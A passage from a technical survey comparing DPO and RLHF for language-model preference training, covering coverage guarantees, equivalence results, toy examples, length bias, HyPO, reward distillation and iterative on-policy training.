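If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for the first two answers, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss is at its minimum whenever $b$ is zero, so the third answer can have any probability below 1. RLHF multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so the third answer, whose reference probability is zero, stays at zero whatever score the reward model gives it.

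Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that this counterexample needs an infinite reward gap, because one answer always wins. They ask whether DPO can also fail when the true rewards are finite and the policy has learned them well. Their analysis uses two kinds of coverage. Global coverage means that no policy can make any answer more than $C$ times as probable as under the reference model. Local coverage sets such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

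Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on answers that the reference model writes, and suppose that a reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the RLHF objective is at most of these orders:

- $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO;
- $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF, where the local limit applies to policies within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference model.

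Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. In Song and colleagues' example, the third answer again has a reference probability of zero. Suppose the implicit rewards of the other two answers are each too low by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, which moves 9.5% of the total probability to the third answer. The KL divergence is then infinite and the objective is minus infinity. RLHF avoids this because bounded scores keep its KL divergence below $2R/\beta$. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF fails on the same example if the reward model can output unbounded scores. They consider that unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit.

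### The case for sameness

In contrast, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optima regardless of the number of preference pairs or their coverage, provided that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express the same reward functions.

RLHF first searches a set of reward functions for the one that makes the recorded labels most probable, then finds the best policy for it. DPO searches directly for the policy that makes the labels most probable. If every reward function available to RLHF corresponds to a policy available to DPO, and vice versa, the two searches find a matching reward function and policy, and the second stage of RLHF only converts that reward function into the policy. With a reference model, the theorem also requires that the network can represent the optimal policy exactly.

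The condition on the two sets is plausible because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing only the final layer. Swamy and colleagues also argue from information theory that sampling in PPO cannot add any information about what people prefer, because the labels for new samples come from a reward model trained on the original pairs.

### The freedom in the reward model

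The three-answer example helps reconcile these results. Raters chose the medium answer over the short one 55% of the time, so the reward-model loss is lowest when the medium answer scores 0.2 higher than the short one. The long answer appears in no pair, so its score does not affect the loss.

| Reward scores (short, medium, long) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
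| 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

These are policies A and B from before. Each reward function has exactly one best policy, but the labels fit both reward functions equally well. The labels therefore don't determine a unique policy in RLHF any more than in DPO, but in RLHF the ambiguity arises earlier, when developers train the reward model. Every DPO solution in this example is also the RLHF policy for some reward function that fits the labels, so the two sets of solutions are identical.

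Which solution training reaches depends on how the networks generalise. A reward model with a separate score for each answer, all starting at zero, ends with −0.1 for short, 0.1 for medium and 0 for long, which leads to policy A. A reward model that can learn only a weight on length ends with scores that rise by 0.2 from short to medium and again from medium to long, which leads to policy B. As shown earlier, DPO reaches the same two policies when the policy itself has the corresponding form. If the reward model and the policy have different forms, PPO and DPO reach different policies.

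| Reward model learns | Policy learns | Long answer under RLHF | Long answer under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score per answer | A score per answer | 24% | 24% |
| A weight on length | A weight on length | 87% | 87% |
| A score per answer | A weight on length | 45% | 87% |
| A weight on length | A score per answer | 87% | 24% |

In the first two rows, Swamy and colleagues' condition holds and the methods agree. In the third, the policy cannot match the reward model's preference for the medium answer over both others, so RLHF produces a compromise with probabilities of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. This policy has a DPO loss of 0.692, slightly above the minimum of 0.688. The first half of Xu and colleagues' theorem therefore also needs the assumption that the policy is flexible enough to represent the RLHF optimum. The last two rows also show that neither method always produces longer answers than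 the other.

### When the reference probability is tiny but not zero

Both counterexamples give the third answer a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. (Sampling rules can still exclude answers in practice. Xu and colleagues sampled only from the 200 likeliest tokens at each step of PPO.)

Suppose the third answer in Xu and colleagues' example has a reference probability of one in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF can then also give it 90% of the probability if the reward model scores it about 1.5 above the first answer. A reward model could easily make an error of that size on an answer unlike its training data. In Song and colleagues' example, the same change reduces the KL divergence from infinity to 1 nat, a penalty of 0.1 in the objective. If the third answer's reference log-probability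 is instead −100, typical of a particular 80-token answer, the penalty is about 0.9.

What survives is a ceiling on how far RLHF can go when scores have a limit. If they lie between $-R$ and $R$, then for every answer

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{2R/\beta}$$

The DPO loss does not limit how much more probable an answer can become, but RLHF does. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF can make an answer at most $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as probable as it was before fine-tuning, so it cannot produce a policy that mostly writes a string whose log-probability was −100.

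The ceiling does little to limit length. The earlier model, which stops with probability 1/80 at each token, has about a 0.004% chance of writing more than 800 tokens, ten times its average. A reward within the limits can raise this chance to more than 99.9%, or make nearly half of all answers longer than 1,600 tokens. Xu and colleagues clipped reward scores at 20 in their own PPO runs, which at $\beta = 0.1$ allows a divergence of up to 400 nats.

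The gap between the two coverage conditions also narrows with realistic numbers. A policy can put a fifth of its probability on a single answer to which the reference model assigns a log-probability of −100, and its KL divergence from the reference model can still be under 20 nats. The local constant can therefore be almost as huge as the global one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on KL divergence still permits exponentially large probability ratios, and they assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

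### Comparisons on trained models

Xu and colleagues also tested their claim in a small experiment where no reference probability was zero. They used eight prompts with eight possible answers each, small neural networks for the policy and the reward model, and preference pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of several uncovered answers, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low, and its policy found the best answers. The two methods can therefore generalise differently from the same pairs, though the experiment covered only one toy problem.

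Their experiments with language models from 2023 suggest the same thing. They compared a reference model trained on unrelated data with one closer to the preference data.

| Task | Reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe answers, Llama-2-7B | General fine-tuning | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| | Further tuned on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| Programming problems solved within five attempts, CodeLlama-13B | Pretrained only | 0.24% | 13.8% |
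| | Fine-tuned for the task | 12.8% | 15.1% |

DPO depended much more on the choice of reference model than PPO did, as one would expect if DPO suffers more from poor coverage. But narrow data also hurt PPO. When Xu and colleagues trained on only a subset of the Helpful and Harmless dataset, the score a separate reward model gave PPO's answers fell from 0.718 to 0.602. DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544, close to the supervised model's 0.532.

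These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the algorithm. In the programming tasks, PPO received the results of running its own programs on test cases, information that fixed pairs do not contain. The best version of PPO also updated the reference model during training, so it no longer optimised the objective from which DPO is derived. Such details had a large effect. With CodeLlama-34B, basic PPO solved 18.0% of introductory programming problems and the improved version solved 44.4%, compared with 38.6% for the supervised model.

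### Why online training still wins

Swamy and colleagues removed most of these differences. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for both methods. The offline version trained on the human-labelled pairs. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on those same pairs, starting from the same supervised model. Then they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. They kept all other settings the same.

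By their theorem, the two versions should have performed equally well, but the online version did better. When they reduced the amount of human data, the online model's win rate, judged by GPT-4o, remained 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a model already trained with offline DPO. The improvement also appeared in a direct measure of how well the policy fitted the labels while staying close to the reference model, so it did not depend only on GPT-4o's judgments.

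They considered several explanations and found evidence against each as a full account:

- **Better control of divergence.** Both versions used the same form of regularisation, yet the gap remained.
- **Easier optimisation.** If extra samples merely made the search easier, more of them should help. Adding prompts from another dataset nearly tripled the training set but hardly changed the win rate.
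- **More varied data for the reward model.** The online round still helped when all the preference data came from one supervised model.
- **Better generalisation to unfamiliar answers.** The separate reward model was indeed better at choosing among new samples, but it was also more accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. Something must have made it easier to learn in the first place.

Their own explanation is that learning to check an answer is easier than learning to generate one. A reward model only has to judge a finished summary, while a policy has to choose every token based on all the ways the summary could continue. Although each reward function corresponds to one optimal policy, the policy can be a much more complicated function. A network that tends to learn simple functions from limited data will therefore find a good reward function sooner than a good policy. The second stage of RLHF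 searches only for the best policy under this simple reward function, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

To test this, Swamy and colleagues used two tasks where checking a summary should be no easier than writing one. In one, the summaries had only two words, and online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. Checking then requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can also write it. Online training did not improve results there, although another pass of offline DPO improved them slightly. They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that the checking task is simple.

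The explanation fits all their results, but the two tests are not decisive, because two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve and a reward model may be unable to learn ROUGE-L from the available data. The experiments also cover only one main task with small models. Even if the explanation is right, a simple reward function is not necessarily a good one. "Longer is better" is a very simple reward function, and in the three-answer example the simpler reward model leads to 87% long answers.

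### What happens when the policy cannot express the reward

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* examines the case where Swamy and colleagues' condition fails because the policy is less flexible than the true reward function. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry, DPO then chooses the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij}\big)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the true chance that $i$ wins, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the chance implied by the policy. As noted earlier, the counts affect the result only when no policy fits every pair.

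The paper's example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$. Taking $\beta = 1$, the results depend on which pairs raters compare:

| Training | $\theta$ | First | Second (best) | Third | Average true reward |
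|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, first against third only | 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, first against second only | −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

In the second row, the labels correctly favour the first answer over the third. The policy can learn this only by raising $\theta$, which also makes the best answer less likely. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited labels. RLHF cannot lower the average reward if the reward model is accurate, because the policy can always stay at the reference model, which incurs no KL penalty. The same could happen with length. If a policy could adjust only a weight on length, the most frequent kind of comparison would determine that weight for every answer.

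The reference model here gives each answer a probability of one third, so global coverage is perfect, yet DPO still fails. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's answers.

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so the example exaggerates the problem. Results from the paper's remedy, AuxDPO, give some indication of how much the problem matters in practice. AuxDPO adds an extra adjustable number for each labelled answer to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The extra numbers may also have helped in other ways, for instance by absorbing mistaken labels.

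### A condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods share an objective only if the reference model is not too strongly opposed to the labels. For each pair, they compare the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. RLHF changes the difference by the reward gap divided by $\beta$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

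Their condition is that the right-hand side is positive for every pair, so that the RLHF policy makes the preferred answer the more probable one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −90. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.2 raises the log-probability difference only from −10 to −8, so the condition fails and RLHF stops with the rejected answer still far more probable. If every label favors the preferred answer, DPO keeps increasing the difference without limit.

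With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of preference pairs. They also deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% of the data, then trained on the rest. Ordinary DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval. Their method, which adds a margin to the loss, reached 27.6% with shorter answers (an average length of 1,699, against 1,958 for DPO).

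The experiment shows that DPO performs poorly with a poor reference model, but the condition does not separate DPO from RLHF as sharply as the theorem suggests. Yang and colleagues note that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the condition does. In the earlier example, raters choose the medium answer over the short one 55% of the time. If the reference model makes the short answer $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the medium one, the log-probability of the medium answer minus that of the short one starts at −3. The reward gap adds only 2 nats, so the condition fails, yet both DPO and RLHF end at a difference of −1. If every label favoured the medium answer instead, DPO's margin would grow without limit, but so would the gap between the reward model's scores. The two methods differ when DPO is trained on one-sided labels and RLHF uses the true, finite reward.

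The figure of 45.5% also reflects length more than alignment. The difference in log-probability between two complete answers had a standard deviation of about 47 nats, while the reward term averaged only 0.2. At 1.25 nats per token, a length difference of fewer than 40 tokens produces a 47-nat gap. Because longer answers are usually less probable, the condition will often fail when the preferred answer is longer.

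### DPO, IPO and SLiC

The choice of direct method matters too. Rafailov and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia model on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method.

With all three losses, win rates followed a hump as the KL divergence grew. They improved at first and then declined, as they do in RLHF when PPO exploits an imperfect reward model. Earlier researchers had described the RLHF curve with the formula

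$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula also fits the win rates of the direct methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits about equally well, so the data support the hump more than this particular formula. The similar shape suggests that removing the separate reward model does not remove over-optimisation.

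The win rate also rose and then fell within single training runs. When a small $\beta$ allowed the 6.9B model to move far from the reference model, most runs performed best after about a quarter of an epoch. After that, the KL divergence kept growing while the win rate fell. The 1B model drifted furthest and declined almost immediately. IPO drifted least for a given $\beta$, and at 6.9B it showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC performed similarly to each other.

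The three-answer example suggests why IPO drifts less. With the same 55% preference and $\beta = 0.1$, the three losses have their minima at very different probability ratios.

| Loss | Medium-to-short ratio | Long answer, a score per answer | KL in nats | Long answer, a weight on length | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 2.7 | 31% | 0.08 | 67% | 0.27 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 24% | 0.27 | 87% | 0.66 |
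| SLiC | 22,000 | 0.7% | 1.06 | over 99.9% | 1.10 |

Under IPO, a weak preference produces only a small change, while under SLiC any majority produces a margin of one. IPO also limits drift by penalizing margins beyond its target. In practice, DPO and SLiC may give similar results because training usually ends long before either loss reaches its minimum.

Under every loss, the long answer's share of the probability still depends on how the policy generalises, so a smaller ratio does not control it. The toy tree experiment described earlier supports this, since training with each of the three losses moved probability to sequences that appeared in no pair.

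### How the start and the stopping time select a solution

If many policies minimise the loss, the starting point and the length of training help to determine which one a developer gets. The three-answer example makes this easy to calculate. Start DPO at the reference model and use gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. The long answer's probability then changes as follows:

| Gradient steps | A score per answer | A weight on length |
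|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 32% | 49% |
| 300 | 28% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 84% |
| No limit | 24% | 87% |

If training stops after 100 steps, the policy writes the long answer at most about half the time, however it generalises. Early stopping therefore limits the damage from a bad generalisation, but the policy also learns less of what the labels support.

The starting point can affect the final policy. Suppose the policy has a separate score for each answer and starts with the long answer 20 times as probable as each of the others, while the loss still uses the uniform reference model. Training never changes the long answer's score, so training ends at policy B instead of policy A. In RLHF, the reward model's starting point can have the same effect. If its initial score for the long answer is 0.3 higher than the others, it ends with scores equivalent to 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so the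 best policy is again B. The policy's starting point would not affect where a perfect optimiser ends, because a fixed reward has only one optimum, but a real PPO run that stops early remains closer to where it began.

Stopping early also weakens the link between the two methods. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that the substitution of policy for reward no longer strictly holds once training has constraints such as early stopping or weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero. In the example, a policy with separate scores whose training stops after 300 steps implies that raters choose medium over short 53.9% of the time, not 55%, so it is optimal for a reward function that does not quite fit the labels. In RLHF, developers can choose separate stopping times for the reward model and the policy.

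These choices also affect experimental comparisons. For the dialogue tasks, Xu and colleagues trained DPO for two full epochs but kept the PPO checkpoint with the best validation score. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. Some of that difference may be due to when training stopped, since the direct methods peaked early in Rafailov and colleagues' runs.

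## Do a KL penalty and the model's own samples settle which policy is learned?

Preference labels don't determine how the policy treats unseen answers, whether developers use the labels to train a reward model or to train the policy directly. Two additions to direct training might settle this: a KL divergence penalty measured on answers the policy generates, and new labels for those answers.

### The least-KL policy in the three-answer example

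As Song and colleagues point out, DPO enforces closeness to the reference model only on the labelled answers. A KL penalty is instead estimated from answers sampled from the policy during training. If the policy has moved most of its probability to an answer outside the labelled pairs, the samples will contain that answer and the estimated penalty will rise.

The three policies below all have the minimum DPO loss of 0.688, but their KL divergences from the reference model differ.

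| | Short | Medium | Long | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Least-KL policy | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Policy B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Exactly one of the minimisers has the least KL divergence from the reference model, so even a tiny KL penalty would make the solution unique. That policy still writes the long answer 41% of the time, more than the reference model's 33%, although the long answer was never compared with anything. To fit the labels, the policy must write the medium answer 7.4 times as often as the short one. This uneven split adds to the divergence only when the policy writes one of those two answers, so moving some probability to the long answer reduces the divergence.

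Choosing the least-KL policy also in effect assumes a result for the missing comparison. That policy is the best KL-penalised one if raters would choose the long answer over the medium one 49.4% of the time, but the penalty provides no evidence that they would.

If a full-size language model had a separate parameter for every answer, the same rule would select a policy that behaves just like the reference model. A particular answer of 80 tokens has a probability of around $e^{-100}$, so the policy could fit all the labelled ratios with almost no increase in KL and leave everything else as it was. Training changes a real model's behaviour because answers share parameters, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the direction still depends on how the network generalises.

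The policy that can adjust only a weight on length has a single DPO minimiser, which writes the long answer 87% of the time. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of about 0.006 to the loss halves the weight and lowers the long answer's share to 67%. But it also lowers the ratio of medium to short answers from 7.4 to 2.7, so the policy loses much of the preference for medium over short that the labels support.

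### The KL cost of longer answers

A KL penalty would still restrain length if producing long answers required a large KL divergence from the original model. In the stopping example, where the original model ends its answer with probability 1/80 at each token, it requires only a small one.

| Average length | KL in nats | Penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ | Preference rate that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|
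| 160 tokens (2×) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 50.8% |
| 320 tokens (4×) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 800 tokens (10×) | 6.7 | 0.67 | 66% |

The last column converts the penalty into a Bradley-Terry preference. An average reward increase of 0.03, which corresponds to winning 50.8% of comparisons, offsets the penalty for doubling the length. A reward model could easily make an error of that size.

Measurements on trained models also suggest that a policy can move far from the reference model without writing longer answers. Park and colleagues compared KL divergence with answer length in Pythia 2.8B models trained at different values of $\beta$, with and without an explicit length penalty, and found only a weak correlation. With the penalty, models trained at small $\beta$ wrote answers about as short as those from ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, but they were further from the reference model, and GPT-4 preferred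 their answers more often. Raising $\beta$ enough to hold length down would also have prevented some of the useful changes.

### HyPO: DPO with a KL term on the policy's own answers

Song and colleagues combine the two kinds of data in a method called hybrid preference optimisation, or HyPO. They start from the earlier result that bounded reward scores keep RLHF within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Ideally, DPO would search only among policies within that limit. Since nobody knows the right limit, they subtract a KL penalty with an adjustable coefficient $\lambda$ instead. Each training step works as follows:

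1. Take a batch of labelled pairs and compute the ordinary DPO loss.
2. Take prompts from the dataset and let the current policy write an answer to each.
3. For each of these new answers, compute the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, and treat it as a fixed number.
4. Update the policy to reduce the DPO loss, and at the same time change the log-probability of each new answer in proportion to $-\lambda$ times its log-ratio.

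The last step follows the gradient of the KL divergence. Suppose the policy generates an answer whose log-probability is −90 under the policy and −100 under the reference model. The log-ratio is 10, so the update makes the answer less likely. If the policy gives an answer a lower probability than the reference model does, the update makes it more likely. This requires no labels, reward model or critic, but the policy has to generate text during training, which ordinary DPO avoids.

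At policy B in the three-answer example, the DPO gradient is zero because the ratio between the labelled answers is already correct. But 87% of the policy's samples are the long answer, whose log-ratio to the reference model is 0.96, so HyPO's KL term pulls the policy back towards the least-KL policy.

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with three random seeds and asked GPT-4 to judge the results.

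| Model | Method | Win rate | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the win rate and reduced the divergence at both sizes. It also drifted less than DPO when training continued for five epochs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO had a higher win rate in earlier work with a similar set-up.

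The experiment cannot show whether HyPO prevents length growth, because it limited summaries to 53 tokens. In Park and colleagues' experiments, DPO roughly doubled the average summary length to about 75 tokens, and a 53-token limit would have cut off most of that growth. The remaining divergence of 49 nats is also large, more than seven times what a tenfold increase in length requires in the stopping example.

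In a second test, on general conversation, Song and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The raw AlpacaEval win rate was 30.9% after DPO and 32.2% after HyPO, while the length-controlled rates were 28.4% and 30.7%. The original model's length-controlled rate of 26.0% was slightly above its raw rate of 25.3%. Both kinds of training reversed that order, which suggests that both made answers longer relative to the baseline, with HyPO perhaps adding less length.

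### Reward distillation and pessimism

Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model without reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model on the preference pairs, then fit the policy's implicit reward to its scores. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss is

$$\left(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\right)^2$$

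They call this reward distillation. If the reward model scores one answer 0.5 higher than the other and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the difference in log-ratios is 5 nats. Because this target is finite, the loss doesn't push the rejected answer's probability to zero, whereas DPO's loss does when one answer wins every comparison.

Distillation on the labelled pairs alone does not determine the policy's probabilities for unseen answers, because the loss again contains only differences between answers in the data. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation recovers the RLHF optimum if the training pairs cover every possible answer. Developers can add as many unlabelled pairs as they like, including pairs with long answers, because the reward model supplies the scores. The policy then learns from those scores, whether or not they are accurate.

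They respond to this uncertainty with *pessimism*, considering a set of plausible reward models and looking for the policy that improves most over the reference model under the least favourable of them. In the three-answer example, the set could contain every reward function that fits the labels, with any score for the long answer. Raising the long answer's probability above its original third then does badly under a function that scores it very low, and reducing it does badly under one that scores it very high. The best guaranteed result comes from leaving it at one third, which gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.59 and 0.33.

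Fisch and colleagues prove that, among the optimal policies for the rewards in the set, the pessimistic policy is closest to the reference model. They measure closeness by the *forward* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the reference model's answers. The RLHF penalty and HyPO use the *reverse* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's answers. In this small example, the forward version leaves the long answer at 33%, while the reverse version raises it to 41%.

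#### The experiment with different length biases

To test these methods on data with a known length bias, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on the Reddit summary comparisons and used it to relabel all the pairs. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of cases, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens. They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs from the relabelled data. The longer summary won in 20% of the pairs in the first set, 30% in the second, and so on up to 80%.

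They trained a small PaLM 2 model on each set and scored its summaries with the oracle. Besides DPO and IPO, they tried four methods:

- distillation from a single reward model;
- distillation from a single reward model with a forward KL penalty;
- distillation from five reward models with the same penalty;
- DPO with the penalty but no distillation.

The five-model version used reward models each trained on a subset with a different length bias, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

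When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, all three distillation methods scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO, and the five-model version was generally the best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best and scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO. DPO with the KL penalty but without distillation did not outperform the distillation methods, which suggests that the finite reward targets mattered more than the penalty.

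The five-model version fits the policy to whichever reward model is already closest to its implicit reward. Fisch and colleagues found that when the training data favoured short summaries, the closest reward model often favoured long ones. This helped the score because the oracle also favours longer summaries. An ensemble of checkpoints from the training of one reward model, which presumably shared the same bias, brought no gain.

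The experiment therefore measures how well a method withstands labels that disagree with the evaluator. It does not test whether distillation keeps answers short, and in the sets that favoured short summaries, higher scores may even have accompanied longer output. Building the ensemble also required knowing in advance that length was the feature to vary. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias, the benefit was small. A Gemini model chose the five-model version's answers over DPO's in 49.7% of cases and chose DPO's in 46.9%.

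### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

Having a judge compare answers sampled from the current policy adds the missing comparisons to the data. Suppose DPO has reached policy B. About a fifth of the pairs sampled from B contain the long and the medium answer. If the judge chooses the long one in only 45% of these pairs, DPO on enough of the judge's labels lowers the long answer's share from 87% to 11%. No KL penalty could have made this correction, because it requires data on which answer the judge prefers.

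Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this process can be efficient. In each round, the current policy writes new pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO trains on them with the original reference model. Every update brings the policy closer to the target, so its next samples are more informative. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy's samples represent the target policy's, $R$ the largest possible distance to the target, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. In the worst case, the number of labels needed is of the order of

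- $C/\varepsilon^2$ for training on a fixed set of samples from the starting policy;
- $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C \log(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger, for training in rounds.

Ignoring constant factors, the requirements are a million labels and about 39,000 labels, respectively, when $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Both methods still need around $C$ labels before they learn anything useful, and $C$ can be very large if the target is far from the starting policy.

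The proof assumes a simple class of policies and a judge whose labels follow Bradley-Terry with the true rewards. Kim and colleagues note that with any other judge, the policy converges to that judge's preferences. If a length bias makes the judge choose the long answer over the medium one 55% of the time, fresh labels still determine which policy training reaches, but it is the wrong one, policy B.

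### Repeated rounds with a changing reference model

Many iterative pipelines also replace the reference model after each round with the policy they have just trained. Kim and colleagues show that this changes the solution even if every round is perfect. For a fixed reward, the first round multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, the second multiplies the result by the same factor again, and after $K$ rounds

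$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training for $K$ rounds, with the previous round's policy as the reference each time, is the same as a single round with $\beta$ divided by $K$. The KL penalty in each round only limits the distance from the previous policy. In the stopping example, one round at $\beta = 0.1$ doubled the average length to 160 tokens. Adding a second round with the new policy as the reference would be equivalent to a single round at $\beta = 0.05$, at which the model never stops.

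Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the original reference model or, if it has to change, subtracting the implicit reward that the policy has already gained. In their experiments, on-policy DPO with the original reference model improved steadily across rounds.

Chen and colleagues analyse the cases in between for IPO. In their model, the reference for the next round is a mixture of the current policy and a fixed one:

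$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu_t}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0 if the reference model never changes and 1 if each new policy replaces it completely. The compared answers come from a distribution $\mu_t$, which is also a mixture, with a share $\omega$ from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source.

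In the earlier IPO example, raters choose medium over short and long over medium 55% of the time, and long over short 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, a single round gives the long answer a probability of 51%. Repeating the rounds leads to the following limits.

| $\alpha$ | Long answer in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 99% |
| 1 | 100% |

A mild preference for the long answer can make the policy almost certain to write it if the reference model mostly follows the policy. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the preferences rank the answers consistently and are stronger between answers further apart in the ranking. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy learns to write only the top answer. With $\alpha$ below 1, it keeps some variety, but gets arbitrarily close to writing only the top answer as $\omega/\big(\beta(1-\alpha)\big)$ grows. If the ranking reflects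 a bias towards length, the top answer is the longest one.

Sampling from the policy can also sharpen the IPO optimum, even if the reference model stays the same. Suppose answers A, B and C have Bradley-Terry rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the reference model is uniform. If all three appear equally often in comparisons, IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ makes A about 6 times as probable as B. But an improving policy will rarely write C. If the comparisons come almost entirely from A and B, in equal numbers, A becomes 10 times as probable as B, because A's win rate exceeds B's by more against these stronger answers than against C.

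When preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with the same probability, a complete replacement of the reference model in each round always makes the balanced policy unstable. The policy then keeps shifting among the three answers. With a fixed reference model, $\beta = 0.1$ and all samples from the current policy, the same happens once the winning probability exceeds about 67%. Chen and colleagues also prove that the rounds converge, for any preferences, if

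$$\alpha + \frac{\omega}{2\beta}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\| < 1$$

where the norm measures how far the table of preferences $P$ is from indifference. Developers can therefore stabilise training by raising $\beta$, mixing in older data or anchoring the reference model.

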